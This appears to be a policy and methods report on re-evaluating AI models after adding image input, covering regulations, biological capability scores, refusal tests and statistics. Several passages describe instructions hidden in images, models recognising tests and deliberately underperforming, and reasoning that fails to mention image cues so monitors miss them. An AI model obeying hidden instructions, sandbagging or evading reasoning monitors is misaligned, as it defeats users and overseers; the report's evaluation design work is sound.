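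Ordinary software is designed for a person looking at a screen. A model with vision can operate it in a loop. The model receives a screenshot, identifies the buttons and fields, and chooses what to click or type. Another program carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. A text-only model can use programs that accept typed commands or describe their controls in words, but it can't read a display that exists only as pixels.

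Small improvements in reading a screen can make a model much more likely to finish a long task, because errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model never recovers from a mistake. If it completes each step with probability s, it finishes the task with probability s^50, which is 36% when s is 98% and 78% when s is 99.5%. A model that misses words and merges labels, as GPT-4V did, would rarely complete a long task. A test of autonomy from that period may therefore have shown that models couldn't do tasks that better vision has since made possible.

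Current models can operate software. OpenAI says Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records, and install and test programs. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These scores reflect planning as well as vision, so they don't isolate vision's contribution. But they measure how well a model can act through ordinary software, which is part of what a developer has to assess before claiming that the model can't operate independently. A text-only test of autonomy would miss anything the model can do only by seeing a screen.

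### People and places in photographs

Some capabilities have no text result to reuse. A text model can't recognise a stranger's face or work out where someone took a photograph, and a written description usually leaves out the details needed to do either. For example, "a woman with brown hair in front of a café" fits many people and many cafés.

The GPT-4V system card shows why testers should distinguish between a model that can't do a task and one that refuses to. OpenAI tested how accurately the model identified people by having it choose among five options, and reports that it steered the accuracy to 0%. Guessing would give about 20%, so a score of zero shows that the model was refusing. It doesn't show that the model couldn't recognise anyone, and anything that weakens the refusal might restore the ability.

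For geolocation, OpenAI relied on evidence that GPT-4V lacked the capability. It found that the model could generally identify no more than the city, which made it hard to find a person's exact location with the model alone. OpenAI tested this on images, so it was the right kind of evidence, but the result applies only to GPT-4V. A developer with a more capable model would have to measure again.

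### Image questions in the 2026 reports

In the biological tests that developers and SecureBio published in 2026, the VCT is usually the only one they describe as including images:

| Model and source | Questions used | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Text and images | 55.8%, combined |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | Text and images | 59%, combined |
| GPT-5.5 before release, SecureBio | Text and images | 52.0%, combined, with a separate chart for text-only questions |
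| Beam, Reflection AI | Text only, revised version | 52% |

SecureBio's separate chart is the most useful format for reusing text results, because readers can compare a model's text-only score with its score on the full test. The other rows don't allow that comparison. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* also lists the VCT among its biological tests.

Evidence can also be reused across models, as in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5, so it ran only automated biological tests, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. Yet Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the VCT, at 59% against 56%. The difference is small, and Anthropic had other reasons for ranking Mythos 5 higher, including a protein-design exercise in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs while two runs of Opus 5 failed to finish.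 Still, evidence from a stronger model covers images only if that model is also at least as good with images, and a combined VCT score can't establish this.

### When knowledge is the limiting factor

A defender of reuse can reply that many dangerous projects are limited mainly by knowledge, which text tests already measure. Three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests contain no images. One of these three, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially concerning. All 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48% and 61% on it, while SecureBio puts the median expert score below 31%. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

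These results support reusing text evidence that shows a dangerous capability. A developer who finds expert-level knowledge with text tests has enough reason to add safeguards, and image tests can't remove that reason. OpenAI treats Astra as having High capability in biology, which in its framework means that the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests behind that decision, and OpenAI mentions images in only one of the four, so the decision would probably have been the same without images.

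The reply also applies to some findings that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI's next level, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI currently tests for this level with four prediction tasks about proteins, viruses and mutations, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all of them. Researchers write genetic and protein sequences as strings of letters, so a model can receive them as text. If a model can't make these predictions from the sequences, being able to read photographs is unlikely to help much.

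Reusing text results works less well where the obstacle is practical skill. OpenAI names wet-lab work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as one of the main obstacles for novices. Some of that knowledge is visual, such as what a healthy culture or a failed experiment looks like. SecureBio reports that an expert showed a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, and the model interpreted them correctly and judged their significance well. This is one anecdote, but the model could not have seen those figures discussed in published text. GPT-4V had struggled even to read the labels in scientific figures, so OpenAI's 2023 reason for reusing its text assessment would need new evidence today.

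## Which evaluations need to be run again

A developer that adds image input to a tested text model has to decide which tests to repeat. Laws and codes of practice require developers to reassess a model before release if it has changed in certain ways, but none of the rules below lists added image input as one of those changes. They also leave most of the choice of tests to the developer.

### The EU code of practice

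The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can show that it meets these duties. Using the code is voluntary, and the Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

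Under the code, a developer writes a Model Report before release, explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" those reasons. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, perhaps from further post-training or new tools, and a material change in how people use it. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model.

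Adding vision would usually qualify as a material change. The code lists the ability to process several kinds of input, including images, among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a text model that gains image input gains a listed capability. A developer could still argue that the change is immaterial for a particular risk. For example, Meta reused its cyber tests on the grounds that vision has little to do with hacking, and a developer might use the same reasoning to argue that adding vision is immaterial for cyber risk. That would be much harder to argue for laboratory biology.

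A developer making a new assessment need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. It could therefore keep its text results if it can show that the model's behaviour on text is unchanged. However, its evaluations must cover "the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", so text tests alone would not be enough if photographs could help someone get advice on making a weapon.

The code also offers a way to avoid the unrecorded assumptions that Kelly and McDermid warned about. The Model Report has to list foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. The developer of a text model could list "users can send images" as one of them. Adding image input would then be a listed ground for an update, so nobody would have to argue later about whether the change was material.

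### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For example, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators. It makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as chemical and biological weapons or cyber attacks, and all of these conditions must hold:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
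- The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in architecture, capabilities or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

The earlier model must qualify as a safe reference. It must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full assessment, and the developer must know enough about how it works.

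A text-only predecessor is a poor reference for a model with vision. The benchmark condition is hard to apply because the text model has no score on questions that include pictures. The developer could give it written descriptions instead, but a good description already includes some of the help an expert would provide. Freezing the language backbone makes the two models' text scores match almost automatically, but it doesn't supply the missing image scores or rule out new ways to cause harm, such as operating software from screenshots.

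The comparison works better when the earlier model also accepts images. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5 has a similar structure. Opus 5 scored three points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, but if both models answered all 322 questions, the standard error of the difference is about four points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With an error that large, the test could also miss a real increase of several points. Under the code, developers are to allow a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors, and here that margin would have to be larger than the gap.

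If a reference model later loses its status as a safe reference, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped. A company that uses one text model as the reference for several vision models could therefore have to reassess them all at the same time.

### Triggers based on computing power

Many companies add vision to a text model that someone else trained. In the EU, such a company takes on a model provider's duties only if its change is significant. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, a law firm's guide, explains that a change is significant if it greatly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that this has happened when

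C_change / C_original > 1/3

C_change is the compute used for the modification, and C_original is the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning and adaptation to fall below this threshold. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, but it says it will base its enforcement on them.

Published training times show how vision training could stay below the threshold. Meta's figures for Llama 3.2 Vision add up to about 246,000 GPU hours for the smaller model and 1.78 million for the larger one. The rule for outside modifiers would not apply to Meta, which was changing its own model, but another company could do similar work. The table also includes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 Chat to accept images in about six hours on four GPUs. The last column assumes that the original model was trained on the same kind of GPU at the same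 speed.

| Vision training | GPU hours | The change counts only if the original training took less than |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | about 24 | 72 hours |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 246,120 | 738,000 hours |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 1,775,120 | 5.3 million hours |

The one-third rule would certainly miss the change to LLaMA-2 Chat, because training a chat model with seven billion parameters takes more than 72 GPU hours. Yet that change raised the model's rate of harmful responses to text about fivefold. The Llama 3.2 adapters needed far more computing, but the rule would also miss them if the original text model took longer to train than the time in the last column.

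Freshfields explains that fixed thresholds apply when a company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute. They are a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. If each GPU performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, vision training for the smaller Llama model would have taken about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about ten times the lower threshold and a tenth of the higher one. The same adapter would therefore count as a significant change to a general-purpose model without systemic risk but not to one with systemic risk, where a mistake could do more damage.

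A company can calculate a compute threshold before starting work, and the threshold spares small developers from documenting a whole model after a slight adjustment. But it measures how much computation training uses, while the risk depends on what users can do with the new input and on whether training weakened the model's refusals. Regulators could keep the threshold and add a second trigger for any new kind of input. The code already lets companies do something similar. They choose when to run extra, lighter evaluations and may base that choice on compute, user access or a model's affordances (what its setup allows it to do).

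### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA's archived text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the computing used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Because the law counts total computing rather than the size of each change, a model already above the threshold stays above it however small the adapter is.

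A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. According to the National Law Review, this duty is already in effect. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The report must list the kinds of output the model supports, but not the kinds of input. A text model that gains vision may still produce only text, as Llama 3.2 Vision does, so its listed outputs would not change. The report must also cover intended uses, and developers might mention images there, but the law doesn't specifically require them to.

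SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. So whether adding vision triggers a new report depends first on the company's own criteria. Each year, California will review only the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Anthropic has proposed a similar federal rule that would require developers to update a system card if they substantially modified the model.

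A useful company criterion would be short and easy to check, such as treating a model as substantially modified whenever users can send it a kind of input that the last assessment didn't cover. This would apply when a company adds even a small image adapter, and when it trains a model on images from the start but switches on image input after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A model that starts identifying strangers in photographs, or answering far more harmful but non-catastrophic requests, might not fall under this part of the law. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This gives developers another reason to label a result "text input only" when they quote it for a product that accepts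 images.

### Recommendations for each design

The recommendations in the next table are this report's own reasoning and don't come from a law or a published standard. "Reuse" means keeping the text result for the use stated in the cell. "Spot-check" means running a small sample that could detect a large change. "Rerun" means doing a full test on the model that users will receive, even if no earlier image test exists.

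| Evaluation | Frozen backbone | Further-trained backbone | Natively multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text refusals | Reuse, once a check confirms that the model computes the same next-token probabilities | Rerun, because vision training may have weakened refusals | Reuse if testers used the released version, otherwise rerun |
| Refusals with images | Rerun, because the old weights now process image vectors | Rerun, because both the weights and the input are new | Rerun, because joint training doesn't reliably close the gap |
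| Over-refusal | Reuse for text. Rerun with images, because the text tests had no harmless pictures | Rerun for both, because restoring refusals can also block harmless requests | Reuse for text. Rerun with images, because a model that refuses every picture would look safe |
| Dangerous capabilities | Reuse findings that the model has a capability. Rerun findings that it lacks one if pictures could help | Spot-check text abilities, which training may have changed. Rerun visual tasks | Reuse text findings. Rerun visual tasks, because text scores set no upper limit |
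| Instructions hidden in images | Rerun, because the text model couldn't receive them | Rerun, because the backbone has learned to use text in pictures | Rerun, because attacks designed for older models may miss failures |
| Deception tests | Reuse for text. Spot-check with images, because a picture may reveal that the task is a test | Rerun, because training may have changed more than refusals | Reuse for text. Spot-check with images, or rerun if the model operates software |
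| Filters | Reuse for text. Rerun with images, which a text filter can't check | Reuse text filters on prompts. Rerun with images, and rerun filters that monitor internal activity for both | Reuse for text. Rerun with images |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Reuse for text. Rerun with images, because the reasoning may describe things the model didn't see | Rerun, because training may have changed how the model writes its reasoning | Reuse for text. Rerun with images |

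"Reuse" in the natively multimodal column applies only if testers examined the same version of the model. For a frozen backbone, the adapter must also be inactive on text and the system prompt must be unchanged.

A further-trained backbone needs the most new tests, which is a drawback of that design. Freezing the backbone avoids some of them, but the evaluations in almost every row still need some work with images.

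### Hidden instructions, deception and written reasoning

An image can contain instructions that the user doesn't notice. For example, a user might ask a model to summarise a screenshot of a web page that contains a faint instruction to recommend a particular product. Testers should measure how often the model follows the hidden instruction and how often it still completes the user's task. If a text model was tested with similar instructions in documents or emails, those results can help testers choose which wordings to try, but they can't show whether the model treats text in a picture as something to read or as an order. Testers should also use several kinds of attack, since Zhang and colleagues found that rankings of natively multimodal models based on one older attack were unreliable.

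Deception tests place a model in a situation where it could gain something by misleading people. The EU code's definition of deception also includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately performing worse on it. Images can make the test situation more or less convincing. A typed scenario might describe a company's accounting system in two sentences, but a model that operates software needs a realistic screen. If the screen is obviously fake, the model may behave well only because it recognised a test. A spot-check could present the same scenarios in words and in screenshots, then compare how often the model misleads people and how often it mentions being tested.

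Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some developers monitor this text for signs of harmful plans. A monitor that receives only the text can't compare a model's description of a picture with the picture itself. Researchers can test the monitoring by adding an object or a label to the picture that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. If a label changes 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in only 60, a monitor that relies on those mentions would miss the other 40.

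A model's reasoning can also describe an image it was never given. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports on a Stanford University study that tested models on 200 visual questions without any images. All the leading models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. The rate rose to between 90% and 100% when prompts included extra instructions of the kind evaluators often add. A detailed description of an image is therefore poor evidence that the model used one.

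### The no-image control

The Stanford researchers also removed the images from six established benchmarks and tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and on some medical benchmarks they kept as much as 99%.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a text-only model with three billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. According to The Decoder, it beat all the leading multimodal models on the held-out questions and outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and the pattern of correct answers evidently contained enough clues for the model to do this without the images.

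The 70% to 80% figure overstates how much the models could work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%. A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy, but only 64% of its advantage over guessing, since (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 0.64. A model may also use an image to answer a question that it could have answered from the text alone, so the figure doesn't show that models ignore images.

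A high score on a dangerous-capability test with the images removed would make text evidence more useful. If a model can solve most picture questions in a virology test from their wording, a text-only test could have found much of the same knowledge. A similar result on a refusal test would make the image version weaker evidence, because the typed words alone may have revealed the danger.

GPT-5.1 scored lower in nearly all categories when the researchers told it that no image was available and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Testers who announce that the image is missing will therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without it. For a capability test, it is better not to mention the missing image.

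Safety tests also need a blank image, because a picture can weaken refusals whatever it shows. The total effect of adding a picture then splits into two parts:

f_picture − f_none = (f_blank − f_none) + (f_picture − f_blank)

Here f_none is the failure rate for the typed request alone, f_blank the rate with a blank image, and f_picture the rate with the real picture. In Liu and colleagues' test of the smaller LLaVA model on openly harmful requests, the failure rate rose by 59.6 points in total. Adding a blank image accounted for 55.0 points, and the content of the photographs for the other 4.6. A developer with this result should first find out why even a blank image weakens refusals, because collecting more kinds of harmful photographs wouldn't address most of the problem.

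Some replies don't fit the labels "safe" or "harmful". If a user asks how long to cook "this mushroom" and sends no photograph, the best reply is to ask for one. Testers should count such replies separately, because recording them as refusals could make a model appear to recognise a danger that was never in its input.

The control can also catch a simple software fault. If a test program fails to send the pictures, an image test becomes a text test, and testers may not notice if the model invents visual details. They can add a few pictures of random codes and ask the model to read them back. If it can't, they should check the program before trusting any other result.

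### Choosing the items

Testers can reuse an existing text test by making an image version of each request. Both versions should contain the same facts, and the rest of the test should stay unchanged. Testers should run the model both with and without its filters, because a good filter can hide weaknesses in the model.

Some dangers have no useful text version, so tests converted from text will miss them. It helps to start from things users can do only with an image, such as photographing an unfamiliar plant, showing the model a stranger's face, asking what went wrong in an experiment, or letting it operate a program. Specialists in each area can then write requests in which the picture determines the right answer. They should pair each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same words but a different picture, such as an edible mushroom in place of a deadly one, so that a model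 can't get both right from the words alone.

The no-image control can be used to screen these new items. If models reliably give the right answer without the picture, the item doesn't measure what its author intended. The Stanford researchers did this with existing benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of the models they were comparing had answered correctly without an image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions, and the scores changed as follows:

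| Benchmark and model | All questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 68.2% |

The large drops on MicroVQA, a biology benchmark, are partly a result of the method. It removes easy questions, so the remaining ones are harder than average even for a model that sees well. It also removes lucky guesses, and the result depends on which models took part. The researchers say the new scores are suitable only for comparing those models with one another. For a safety test, it would be better to keep the removed items and report them separately, because real users also send requests whose text reveals the danger.

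Tests of dangerous capabilities should give the model the same help that a determined user would give it. The EU code says evaluators should at least match the skill of relevant attackers in getting the most out of a model. An attacker can choose whichever form of input works best, so testers should try text, screenshots and photographs, then use the highest score.

### How many items a test needs

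A small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a developer wants to tell a 5% failure rate from a 7% rate, the two rates OpenAI found for text and speech in GPT-4o. If testers use separate sets of items for the two conditions, the number they need in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The rates are p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.07. The value 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, which means that the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if none existed. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is

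n = 7.84 · (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

The developer therefore needs about 2,200 items in each condition, or 4,400 answers altogether. Larger differences need far fewer:

| Failure rates to tell apart | Items in each condition |
|---|---|
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |

One hundred items per condition seems a reasonable size for a spot-check. That many would very probably have detected the fivefold rise in LLaMA-2 Chat's harmful responses to text, but would usually miss a rise from 5% to 7%. A spot-check that finds no change can therefore rule out a large drop in refusals but not a small one.

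Testing the model on the same requests as text and as images can reduce the number of requests needed. The reduction depends on how often the model fails on both versions of a request. If it fails on both versions of 2.5% of the requests, about 1,400 pairs are enough to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 7% one. If it fails on both versions of 4%, about 800 pairs are enough. If text and image failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number. Testers can run a few hundred pairs first to estimate how often the model fails on both versions.

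To show that an old result still holds, a developer should decide in advance how large an increase in the rate it would accept, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Failing to detect a difference isn't enough, because the test may have been too small. If both true rates are 5% and the largest acceptable increase is two percentage points, this takes about 1,500 items in each condition for 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

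These figures assume that the items are independent and that the judge makes no mistakes, neither of which is likely. Suppose testers make 2,200 items by writing ten versions of each of 220 requests. If the results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the set provides about as much information as 400 independent items. Writing more requests would help much more than writing more versions.

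The judge's errors can also hide a difference. If a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, true rates of 5% and 7% will appear as 5.9% and 7.5%. The test would then need about 4,000 items in each condition. More items won't help if the judge is less accurate on answers about pictures than on answers about text, so people need to check its decisions on both kinds of answer.

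The EU code's standard of rigour for evaluations mentions sample size, statistical significance and power, but it sets no minimum sample size, and no single number suits every risk. A developer that wants a separate result for each of eight kinds of harm needs 2,200 items for each kind. For rare and severe failures, even a perfect score may not be enough. If a model passes all of 3,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test, so a developer still needs experts to look for unusual combinations of words and pictures that nobody thought to include.
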